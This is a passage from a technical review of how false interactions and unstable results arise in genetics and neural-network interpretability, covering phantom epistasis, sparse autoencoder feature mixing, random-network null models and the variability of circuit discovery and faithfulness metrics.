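De los Campos and colleagues noted that nobody can check the conditions for phantom epistasis directly, because they involve a variant missing from the data. Ignatieva and Ferreira partly addressed this problem with a program called Spectre, which tests whether a suitable hidden variant could exist.

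Carriers of a mutation have usually inherited it from one ancestor, so they form a complete branch, or clade, of the family tree at that position in the genome. The tree changes along the genome because recombination mixes chromosomes. Geneticists can reconstruct the sequence of trees from fully sequenced genomes. A hidden variant can mimic an interaction only if its carriers roughly match one of four groups: people with both SNPs, only the first, only the second, or neither. Spectre looks for clades near the two SNPs that match any of these groups.

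For each candidate clade, the program calculates how large an additive effect a hidden variant in that clade would need to produce a false interaction with a given probability. If the required effect is implausibly large, phantom epistasis is an unlikely explanation. A second calculation uses the published test statistic to find how large the hidden effect would have to be for the interaction to lose significance. The third test is a search for evidence against hidden variants. If chromosomes 2 and 3 form a clade at some position, chromosomes 3 and 6 cannot form one there, so no ordinary mutation at that position could be carried by 3 and 6 alone.

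In simulations, Spectre distinguished real interactions from phantom ones well, even when the SNPs were only 500,000 letters apart, as long as the variants had a frequency above 1%. Ignatieva and Ferreira then applied it to 12 pairs of neighbouring SNPs from the 2014 study, using the family trees of 503 Europeans. In the first test, a hidden variant with an effect of only 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations could have explained each pair's apparent interaction, so they could not rule out phantom epistasis for any pair.

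The 12 interactions may still be real, because when a clade closely matches one of the groups, an additive effect and a real interaction predict the same data. Spectre also cannot detect the inflation that Hemani and colleagues described, and it has no obvious counterpart for neural networks, because no family tree limits which features a network can contain.

### Features that an autoencoder misses, mixes or splits

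In a network, the unmeasured cause Z could be a concept that the network represents but the sparse autoencoder does not. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) discusses a natural example. A language model may represent "Starbucks" with its own direction. If the autoencoder lacks a feature for it, the autoencoder may describe the word with its features for "star" and "coffee". Starbucks will then be present mainly when both features are active, as Z was in the plant table.

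Autoencoders do miss features, and in *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that an autoencoder with too few learned features can mix the missing ones into those it has. They built artificial activations from two known features and trained an autoencoder that could learn only one. It learned the first feature correctly when the two occurred independently, but when the second occurred only along with the first, the learned feature also contained the second, at about a quarter of the strength.

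Chanin and colleagues measured this in two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, by adding 64 features to trained autoencoders and continuing training. If the old features had contained parts of the new ones, the extra training should remove those parts and so change the old features. The old features changed less in larger autoencoders, but even in those with 65,536 features they changed more than expected by chance. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found similar mixing in a toy model when the autoencoder was allowed too few active features at once. The mixing varied with the sign and strength of the correlation between features, and disappeared when they were uncorrelated.

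Autoencoders can also divide one concept among several features. *SAEBench* (2025) describes absorption, in which a feature for words starting with S might respond to 95% of them but not the rest, because more specific features respond to those instead. Suppose two learned features, P and Q, each respond to part of a concept's range, and the concept adds b to the output. If a researcher records each feature only as on or off, the output is 0 with neither, b with P alone, b with Q alone and b with both. The contrast is b − b − b + 0 = −b, so P and Q seem redundant. If P and Q never respond together, the output with both is missing and the interaction can't be estimated. Recording how strongly each feature responds could remove the false interaction, if P and Q share the concept's strength between them whenever both are active.

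### Interactions estimated from observed activations

Suppose a researcher runs a model on thousands of prompts, records two learned features and regresses the output on them and their product. The derivation for the plants applies without change, because it uses nothing specific to genetics. Anything in the network that affects the output and is correlated with r, but is missing from the regression, will contribute to the product term. For example, the autoencoder's reconstruction error, the part of each activation that its features fail to reproduce, can contain such causes.

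Koromilas and colleagues also fit products, but to predict the activation itself instead of the model's output. Their autoencoder adds terms for pairs and triples of features, so that it can build "Starbucks" from "star" and "coffee". They report that the strength of a pair's interaction was almost unrelated to how often the two features occurred together (a correlation of 0.06), and take this as a sign that the terms capture how meanings combine. The low correlation does show that the terms don't simply measure co-occurrence. But a missing Starbucks feature could produce the same result, because the size of a phantom interaction depends on the hidden feature's effect and on the four shares, not on how common the pair is. The researchers also steered models towards the compound meaning by adding the interaction directions to the activations, which would work whether the model multiplies two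 features or has a separate direction for Starbucks.

The closest direct evidence concerns main effects. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares the effects that regressions on observed activations predict for a feature with the effects of actually changing it. In the paper's simplest example, two parts of an activation always have the same value, and the output depends only on the second. A regression on the first predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but doing so has no effect.

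They then tested four language models on tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. For features that a standard discovery method had selected, the median actual effect of a small change, calculated from the model's gradients, was 3% to 5% of the regression coefficient. Their formula splits the gap into several terms, and in the median case the term for omitted variables was 41% to 59% as large as the coefficient. When they ablated single features, the regression predicted the direction of the change correctly in 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions from gradients. The regression did poorly partly because it used only the last word position, where many of the features were never active, and a prediction of no change counted as wrong. Guo and colleagues did not test product terms, so their results make false interactions more plausible but do not show that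 they occur.

Statisticians have long known that false interactions can appear even when no cause is missing. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) points out that a model can fit a curved effect of one variable as an interaction between variables correlated with it. If the output depends on x₁² and x₂ is nearly equal to x₁, the product x₁x₂ fits almost as well. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes a simulation in which a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, showed a moderate interaction between two correlated variables that did not interact.

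Correlation can even reverse an interaction's apparent sign. In an example from *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022), the output is x₁x₂ and the two inputs are always equal. The average output is x₁² for a given x₁ and x₂² for a given x₂. Subtracting both averages from the output leaves −x₁x₂, the opposite of the true interaction. But in simulations, *SAILS* (2026) correctly found no interaction for an irrelevant variable strongly correlated with the one under study. These simulations did not test the effect of a missing variable.

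Larger datasets do not solve the problem in networks either. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that when the true effects are additive, a network trained without one of the causes absorbs whatever part of that cause its inputs can predict. In simulations, the bias remained as the training set grew.

As in genetics, a phantom interaction can survive replication. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, train two models on separate halves of the training data and keep only the interactions that the second model reproduces, which removes many that come from noise. But they define a real interaction as one that the learning algorithm finds in every sample, even if the interaction in the process that generated the data is between other variables, so a phantom interaction would pass their test.

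*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) shuffles the outcomes and refits the model many times to see how much apparent interaction arises from noise and correlated inputs. Shuffling also breaks the link between the outcome and any hidden cause, so the phantom interaction would appear only in the unshuffled data and would seem genuine.

Better predictions on new data do not prove an interaction either. De los Campos and colleagues suggest that phantom interactions may help explain why some nonlinear models predict traits better than additive ones in breeding populations, because products of markers recover additive effects that the markers alone miss.

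### Interactions measured by intervention

The argument changes when the researcher sets the features' values directly. For one prompt and one layer, the activation is h₀ + a + c, where a and c are the contributions of two learned features and h₀ is everything else, including the reconstruction error. The researcher runs the rest of the network on h₀ + a + c, h₀ + a, h₀ + c and h₀. If Starbucks has its own direction that the dictionary lacks, it is in h₀ and stays the same in all four runs. If the later layers are linear, the interaction contrast is exactly zero, however strongly Starbucks is correlated with "star" and "coffee" across prompts.

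*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) proves this for any number of features. A non-zero interaction in such an experiment therefore means that the later layers respond non-additively to the edits. Correlation across prompts cannot cause this, so the analogy with phantom epistasis fails here.

Regressions have the same protection if the researcher chooses the predictor values at random. To check the strong interaction between two rows of weights in DNABERT-2, Tzanakakis and colleagues also fitted models to the results of many interventions. One allowed each row its own effect, and another added all 45 pairwise products. The products improved predictions for interventions that the models had not seen, and the largest product was for the same two rows. Because the researchers set the predictor values, a hidden cause could have been correlated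 with them only by chance.

Intervening on features does not prevent this error when the features are mixed. Suppose the dictionary lacks Z, the learned features P and Q each include one unit of it, and the later layers add 1 to the output only when Z exceeds one unit. With both features present, there are two units of Z and the output is 1. With either one alone, or neither, the output is 0. The contrast is 1, the same pattern as in the plant table. The network's response to the edits is non-additive because its response to Z has a threshold, not because it combines the concepts that P and Q supposedly represent.

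An experiment by Ma and colleagues shows that the choice of features can have this kind of effect. They took the 16 most active learned features for each prompt, removed random subsets of them, and measured the share of the change in output that a sum of separate effects could not explain. They then rotated the features, replacing the 16 directions with mixtures of them, and repeated the measurement. The rotation did not change the network, the activation or the space that the directions span. The rotated features showed more interaction in all 18 combinations of model and task. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share rose from 2% to 12%.

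The mixtures were random and probably more thorough than those in a trained autoencoder, so the experiment does not show how much interaction ordinary mixing produces. Better reconstruction may not fix the problem, since across six autoencoders for the same layer of one model, reconstruction error was almost unrelated to how often the additive predictions got the direction of a change wrong.

Networks also differ from the plant example, where Z and the markers are separate stretches of DNA and the markers do not cause Z. In a network, an earlier layer may have computed Starbucks from the words "star" and "coffee". Removing either word from the prompt would then remove Starbucks too, so the words would really interact in their effect on the output. Two learned features in a later layer, where Starbucks already has its own direction, might not interact. A product term fitted to that layer's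 activations could therefore misrepresent how the later layers work and still reflect a real interaction earlier in the network.

### A test that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have removed a known feature from an autoencoder and checked whether others then seem to interact. A fairly simple test would start with a large dictionary and a feature Z that affects the output and is active mostly, but not only, when two other features are. After checking by ablation that those two do not interact, the researcher would regress the output on them and their product, leaving out Z. The formula predicts the size of the false interaction from the effect of Z and how its activity varies with the other two. Adding Z to the regression should remove the false part of the product's coefficient. As a control, the researcher could instead leave out features that affect the output as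 much as Z but are unrelated to the product.

A second part would test for mixing. The researcher would train smaller autoencoders that have no feature for Z, find their versions of the other two features, and ablate these separately and together. An interaction that appears only in the smaller autoencoders would suggest that their features have absorbed parts of Z. Large autoencoders also lack some features, so the researcher should first run both parts on artificial activations, where every feature is known and the output is additive by design.

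## Tests where there is nothing to find: simulated data and untrained networks

Researchers can rarely tell from real data how many of a method's reported interactions are false. They can find out by running the whole analysis on a case with a known answer, either simulated data without interactions or an untrained network. Any interactions the method then reports come from the method itself, the input data or the network's architecture.

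### Two DNA patterns that only add

In *Look at the Loss*, Finkelstein, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020) ran an early test of this kind. Biologists train neural networks to predict how strongly certain proteins bind to a stretch of DNA, then search the networks for interactions between motifs, the short DNA patterns that these proteins recognise. Earlier simulations had checked only that the search ignored motifs with no influence on the outcome. Finkelstein and colleagues tested a harder case, in which two motifs both influence the outcome but do not interact.

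They generated 100,000 random DNA sequences of 100 letters each and planted motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences received only the GATA1 motif, a quarter only the TAL1 motif, a quarter both and a quarter neither. In the negative control, the expected binding signal was proportional to the sum of the binding probabilities, so the effects of the motifs added up. In the positive control, they raised that sum to the power of 1.5, which makes the motifs reinforce each other. They trained 45 networks on each version, using three architectures, three strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and five random seeds.

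To measure an interaction, they replaced one motif, the other or both with random letters and calculated the four-term contrast from the network's predictions. The contrast should have been close to zero in the negative control, but the networks consistently produced large interactions.

The usual safeguard, a comparison with shuffled sequences, did not reveal that these interactions were false. Following earlier work, Finkelstein and colleagues shuffled the letters of each sequence and measured the interaction between the places where the motifs had been. In all 45 networks, interactions were significantly larger in the original sequences than in the shuffled ones. The shuffled sequences were a poor comparison because they contained hardly any strong motifs, and so hardly any main effects. The false interactions were largest where the main effects were largest, so shuffling removed both.

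The contrast correctly described what these networks computed, because the researchers had set all four cells themselves, but it was false as a claim about GATA1 and TAL1. It would mislead someone using a network to learn about biology, even though the same result would be a genuine finding for someone studying a language model to learn about the model.

### Where the false interactions came from

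Finkelstein and colleagues suggest three main causes, one of which is that training often stopped at a poor solution. Networks with larger false interactions made larger prediction errors (rank correlation 0.78), and subtracting the interaction from a network's predictions often improved them. In the positive control, larger interactions were not associated with larger errors.

Another cause is overfitting. Removing the interactions worsened predictions more on the training sequences than on new ones, so some of the interactions had helped the networks fit noise.

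The remaining cause is the scale on which the networks were trained. Before training, the researchers transformed each binding count x into 2√(x + 3/8), which evens out the noise, and they converted the predictions back to counts before measuring interactions. Suppose the count is 0 with neither motif, 100 with either one and 200 with both. The transformed values are 1.2, 20.0, 20.0 and 28.3, which give an interaction of −10.5. A network has to learn exactly this interaction on the transformed scale to predict none in counts. If it predicts 27.3 for both motifs instead of 28.3, the predicted count is 186, which gives a false interaction of −14. An error of that size is realistic, since the networks' mean squared error was about 1.8 and counting noise explains only about 1 of it.

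The architecture also contributed to the false interactions. These networks slide short pattern detectors along the sequence, and a detector can miss a motif near the end unless the network pads the sequence with zeros. Without padding, the false interactions were strongest near the ends, perhaps because the networks were compensating for missed motifs. When Finkelstein and colleagues trained another 90 networks with padding, the strength of the false interactions no longer depended on position, but large ones remained.

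### Does the interaction improve predictions?

A real interaction should help a network predict new data. Finkelstein and colleagues therefore took 7,971 test sequences with both motifs, subtracted the interaction from each prediction and checked whether the errors grew. They used both a paired test, which is based on the change in error for each sequence, and an unpaired test, which compares the whole set of errors before subtraction with the whole set after it. They also tried a null based on the interaction between two randomly chosen positions in the same sequences.

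| test | networks cleared without padding | networks cleared with padding |
|---|---|---|
| **size of interaction, against shuffled sequences** | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| **change in error, against random positions** | 45 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| **change in error, paired** | 44 of 45 | 26 of 45 |
| **change in error, unpaired** | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |

All the networks in the table come from the negative control, so a perfect test would report no interaction in any of them. The three tests based on error also detected the real interaction in every network from the positive control.

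The paired test failed for 19 of the padded networks because their interactions improved predictions slightly. These networks had estimated the main effects inaccurately, and the interaction term corrected part of the error. With thousands of sequences, a paired test can detect even a tiny improvement.

The unpaired test did better partly because it is less sensitive. It does not detect improvements that are small compared with the variation in error between sequences, so it works like a minimum effect size. Its perfect score may not carry over to other data. When Finkelstein and colleagues pooled the 19 networks, the unpaired test gave P = 0.062, and a larger test set might have pushed the P value below 0.05. The test could also miss a weak but real interaction. Finkelstein and colleagues recommend checking whether an interaction improves predictions across several architectures.

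Tests of this kind offer no protection against phantom epistasis, because phantom interactions can improve predictions on new data too.

### What permutation removes in genetics

Geneticists often build a null distribution by permutation. They keep the genotypes fixed, repeatedly shuffle the trait values among the people in a study, and rerun the analysis each time. This preserves variant frequencies and the linkage disequilibrium between variants. But it breaks every connection between genotype and trait, so it removes main effects along with interactions.

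This may do little harm in an ordinary regression that already includes the main effects, but it matters more for methods that score a pair of variants as a whole, such as MDR. Suppose variant A raises the risk of a disease from 10% to 50% and variant B does nothing. MDR sorts the four combinations of A and B into high and low risk, and it will predict the disease far better with the real data than with shuffled data, so the pair passes the permutation test even though A and B do not interact.

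Shuffling also hides the kind of error that Finkelstein and colleagues found. For example, suppose four groups of plants have additive average heights of 10, 12, 13 and 15 cm, and a method always predicts the tallest group 1 cm too low. The method reports an interaction of −1 when the true interaction is zero. After shuffling, every group averages about 12.5 cm, so no group stands out as tallest and the method reports an interaction near zero. The −1 therefore looks significant compared with the shuffled results, even though it comes from the method's error.

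A better null keeps the main effects. The analyst fits an additive model, shuffles only the residuals (the differences between the model's predictions and the observed values) and adds them back to the predictions. The simulated plants still average 10, 12, 13 and 15 cm, so the method makes the same error on them and the −1 no longer looks unusual. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* describes a general way to test machine-learning models against artificial data without interactions. Finkelstein and colleagues point out that this test takes a lot of compute for neural networks, because every point in the null distribution requires training another network.

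Shuffling residuals would not have revealed the inflation that Hemani and colleagues found in the 2014 gene-expression study. The inflation came from noise that was larger in some genotypes than in others, and shuffling residuals spreads the noise evenly across genotypes. Like shuffling the outcomes, it also fails to expose phantom interactions.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Their standard analysis tested a great many spots in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and it found some whose activity was associated with the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and another that is harder to fix.

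Its demonstration uses BERT, an early language model, with every weight replaced by a random number. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged its activations over each sentence and tested whether the averages were related to the review's sentiment. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with sentiment at P < 0.05. These correlations are the equivalent of the salmon, and a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction should remove them.

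The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts sentiment from the activations. It did better than chance on sentences it had not seen, and no correction for multiple tests removes that result, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. An untrained network gives each word its own random but consistent list of numbers, so the average over a sentence still depends on whether it contains words like "terrible", and a probe can learn to use that. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

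To separate what a network has learned from what it merely passes on, the researchers compared the trained BERT with 100 randomised copies. The P value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (number of random networks + 1).

On 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained model did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than the random networks. The gap between the trained model and the random networks widened in the later layers, so the test may have lacked the statistical power to detect a difference. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did better than the random networks.

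A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's representations of their names. The researchers randomised the model's layers but kept its trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than that. Much, but not all, of the location information found in the trained model was therefore already in its embeddings.

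With 100 random networks, the smallest possible P value is 1/101, or about 0.01. This is too large to be significant after a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, and correcting for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small would take about 650,000 random networks. Researchers need fewer random networks if they record only the highest score from each one and compare the trained network's highest score with those, as geneticists do with permuted data. Twenty random networks are then enough to reach P < 0.05.

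### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

The same difficulty affects learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. They then scored how well a language model could explain the features. The language model wrote a description of each feature from passages in which the feature was active, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

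In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, but in the smallest models the random networks scored lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that random networks score well because they preserve each word's identity. For example, a feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays.

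Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and this did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts. In random networks, features responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average interpretability score is not evidence that autoencoders find anything extra in trained networks, but they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra there.

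Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, simulated activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and most were rare, as in real models. Four leading types of autoencoder reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally be considered a good result. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

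Each missing feature could act as an unmeasured cause, like Z in the previous section. The simulation shows how many such features there might be, but it did not test for interactions.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of editing specific facts, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. One of the baselines left considerable room for learning, because it only required each feature's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with some other, useful direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The stricter baselines, which froze the directions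 or the patterns of activity completely, are better null models.

### Too many correct circuits

An untrained network can still contain something to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output, to compute XOR. The inputs of XOR certainly interact, and the researchers wanted to know whether the evidence was enough to identify a single account of how the network computes it.

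They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit. They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, even when activations from other inputs were swapped in. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

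These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. A perfect circuit with one harmless edge added counts as another perfect circuit. Some of the readings also differ only for combinations of values that never occur. In one circuit that Méloux and colleagues list in full, the first layer can be read as computing NAND (not both inputs) and NOR (neither input). If NAND is 0, both inputs are 1, so NOR is also 0. A later neuron therefore never receives NAND = 0 with NOR = 1, and any two gates that differ only in that case fit it equally well. Other readings differ in substance because they use different thresholds to divide the same neuron's activations into 0 and 1.

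The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, but no network had exactly one reading. Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. In these networks there is something to find, because a network that computes OR by chance still computes it, and a circuit that explains how can be correct.

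*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the problem with two neurons. Neurons A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is active. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are both perfectly faithful. They are also the same size, so preferring smaller circuits does not help choose between them. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 shows that the circuit with only B is incomplete, because the full network outputs 1 but that circuit predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both neurons.

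When the input is 1, ablating either A or B alone changes nothing, but ablating both removes the output. The two neurons therefore also interact, with a contrast of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. In this example, the same redundancy produces the interaction and makes the faithful circuit ambiguous.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

The toy networks show that several circuits can be faithful at once. A separate question is whether a published circuit is better than an arbitrary one. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned such questions into statistical tests and applied them to six known circuits. Two were hard-coded into small transformers, so their true structure was known. The other four came from trained models and handled four tasks: continuing a repeated sequence (induction), completing the documentation of a Python function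 (docstring), filling in a later year in "The war lasted from 1973 to 19" (greater-than), and completing the familiar sentences about two names.

Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit.

- *Equivalence*: the circuit should outperform the full model on a prompt about as often as the model outperforms the circuit.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is removed, the performance of the remaining network should be unrelated to that of the full model.
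- *Minimality*: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

| circuit | equivalence | independence | minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **both hard-coded circuits** | pass | pass | pass |
| **induction** | fail | pass | pass |
| **docstring** | fail | fail | pass |
| **greater-than** | fail | fail | fail |
| **name completion** | fail | fail | fail |

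The results are weaker evidence against the circuits than they look, because the equivalence test counts how often the circuit or the model does better and ignores by how much. A circuit that does very slightly worse than the model on every prompt will fail. Passes are also weaker evidence than they look, because each test's null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, and this is harder to reject with fewer prompts. A pass is most convincing when the test had enough power to detect a fault.

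Shi and colleagues also designed more flexible tests that compare a circuit with random ones. In the sufficiency test, they draw many random circuits and count how often the published circuit is more faithful. They conclude that the published circuits are far from random subnetworks, though none of the four from trained models is ideal. They could remove 20% of the edges from two of the circuits with little effect.

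The value of comparing a circuit with random circuits depends on which random circuits the researcher draws. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained an agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small and compared its circuits for seven new tasks with random circuits of the same size. The random circuits had a faithfulness of 0.00 in every case, no better than a circuit with no edges. But the agent's circuits contained between 480 and 1,175 of roughly 32,000 edges, and almost any sensible method should beat a random choice of so few. Khadka also made a more demanding comparison, between the agent's circuit and the same number of top-scoring edges from a standard attribution method. The agent's circuit was at least as faithful in nine of ten tasks.

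*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends this approach from random circuits to random, untrained networks, and from circuits to other kinds of explanation. Comparing a published circuit with random circuits from the same trained network cannot show whether the discovery method would also find a convincing circuit in an untrained one.

### Choosing a null

A null is fair if it preserves everything except the effect being claimed. The nulls in this section preserve different properties, so a result that stands out against one may not stand out against another.

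| null | what it preserves | what a significant result shows |
|---|---|---|
| **shuffled outcomes** | the inputs and their correlations | the outcome depends on the inputs in some way |
| **random weights** | the architecture and the text | training produced the result |
| **random layers, trained embeddings** | also what the embeddings have learned | the trained layers added something |
| **random circuits of equal size** | the trained network | these edges do better than an arbitrary selection |
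| **shuffled residuals** | the main effects | the additive model leaves out something systematic |

Only the last of these is aimed at interactions. The others can support the claim that a feature was learned or that a circuit matters, but two features or heads could pass all four tests even if their effects are purely additive.

Untrained networks could still be useful for studying interactions. An untrained transformer has a softmax and normalisation layers, so it should show how much interaction the architecture produces by itself. None of the studies in this section measured that. Comparing it with a trained network would need care, because its components may have much smaller effects on the output, and small effects usually come with small interactions.

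The control in *Conditional Co-Ablation* may have the same weakness as the shuffled DNA sequences. It was a random set of heads, and their effects were approximately additive. But most heads contribute little to any one task, and heads with small separate effects have little opportunity to interact. A stronger control would use heads that have no known backup relationship but whose separate effects are as large as those of the heads under study.

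## Repeating circuit discovery with new samples and other settings

Researchers can test how stable a circuit is by repeating the search with different prompts, or with another reasonable choice of method, and comparing the selected edges. Three studies from 2026 did this on a large scale, and the edges changed a great deal in all of them. This is direct evidence that circuit searches are unstable, so the claim doesn't rest on the analogy with genetics. The studies reach different conclusions about whether a circuit with different edges is also a different explanation.

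### Edge scores vary from prompt to prompt

Most automated methods begin by scoring every edge. Patching the edges one at a time gives exact scores but requires a separate model run for each edge and prompt, so researchers usually estimate the scores. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to small changes in that activation. It scores all the edges in a few runs, but it assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted prompt and the clean one.

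Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, compared exact scores with EAP's estimates in GPT-2 small. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's score was often close to half the mean for exact scores, and often exceeded the mean for EAP's estimates. Much of the variation therefore comes from real differences in how much an edge matters from prompt to prompt, and the estimation adds to it.

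Averaging over many prompts removes most of this variation. With 100 prompts, the standard error of an edge's average score is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the two are equal. But a circuit search uses these averages to decide whether to keep each edge. Suppose the cutoff is 1.00 and two edges have true scores of 1.05 and 0.95, each with an independent standard error of 0.10. In about a quarter of samples, the weaker edge will score higher than the stronger one. The strongest edges will almost always be kept, but a graph with 32,491 edges may have many near the cutoff.

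Méloux and colleagues measured the effect on whole circuits by repeating the search with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were name completion, greater-than and subject–verb agreement. One of the three ways they changed the prompts was the bootstrap, which draws prompts at random from the original dataset with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all.

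| what changed | mean Jaccard overlap | mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| **bootstrap sample of the same prompts** | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| **new dataset from a broader distribution** | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| **paraphrased prompts** | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Circuit error is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. Two circuits of equal size share 72% of their edges when their overlap is 0.56, and 89% when it is 0.80.

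The table is weak evidence that rewording prompts is harmless. Rewording surprisingly changed the circuits less than resampling did, but the averages cover different tasks because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. In one of the Llama models, circuits for that task disagreed with the full model on about three quarters of the prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) and *Certified Circuits* (2026) cite the same research as evidence that paraphrasing can change a circuit markedly.

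Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and tried seven combinations of settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model. Some of the resulting circuits shared almost no edges with the median circuit, with overlaps of 0.07 for name completion and 0.09 for greater-than. But these circuits are tiny, and an overlap of 0.07 here means that a circuit of nine edges and one of six share a single edge. The name-completion circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so we can learn little from their differences about how the model does the task.

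The greater-than circuits are more informative because they show that very different sets of edges can reproduce the model about equally well. Six of the seven settings gave circuits with nearly the same error, between 0.19 and 0.20, although these circuits ranged from 10 to 28 edges and one had an overlap of only 0.09 with the median circuit.

Some of this instability is ordinary noise. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) extracted 20 circuits per image class from vision transformers, each from a different set of 128 examples, and found that larger sets gave steadily more stable circuits. Wu and colleagues changed the scoring instead. EAP-IG gives equal weight to every step between the corrupted and the clean prompt, even those where the edge's activation barely changes. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the activation changes in that step. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts,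 CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and were about as faithful.

More data cannot remove every difference between discovered circuits. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability, in which several circuits would fit equally well even with unlimited data, as in the small XOR networks. A task may also mix prompts that the model handles differently. When Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each subject–verb prompt in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and hardly any between them. They conclude that different templates activate different circuits, and that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because a task has countless templates. Low overlap supports this conclusion only if circuits from one group also perform poorly on the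 other group's sentences.

### Faithfulness scores depend on the ablation

Researchers usually defend a circuit by its faithfulness, but that measure is unstable too. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then retested the published name-completion circuit. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference when they replaced the outputs of the heads outside it with averages, at specified word positions.

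Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially. With the word positions specified, which best matches the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Replacing activations with those from other prompts instead of with averages tended to lower the score, as did ablating at every position. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

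The score even depends on whether the researcher averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. The averages are equal, so the circuit recovers 100% of the full model's average logit difference. But the percentages for the individual prompts are 75% and 300%, which average 188%. Miller and colleagues found the same discrepancy in the real circuit, along with single prompts that scored tens of thousands of percent. Wu and colleagues think the circuit itself may be fine. They attribute such extreme scores mostly to how the metric is defined, since it divides by the full model's effect and so becomes very large when that effect is small.

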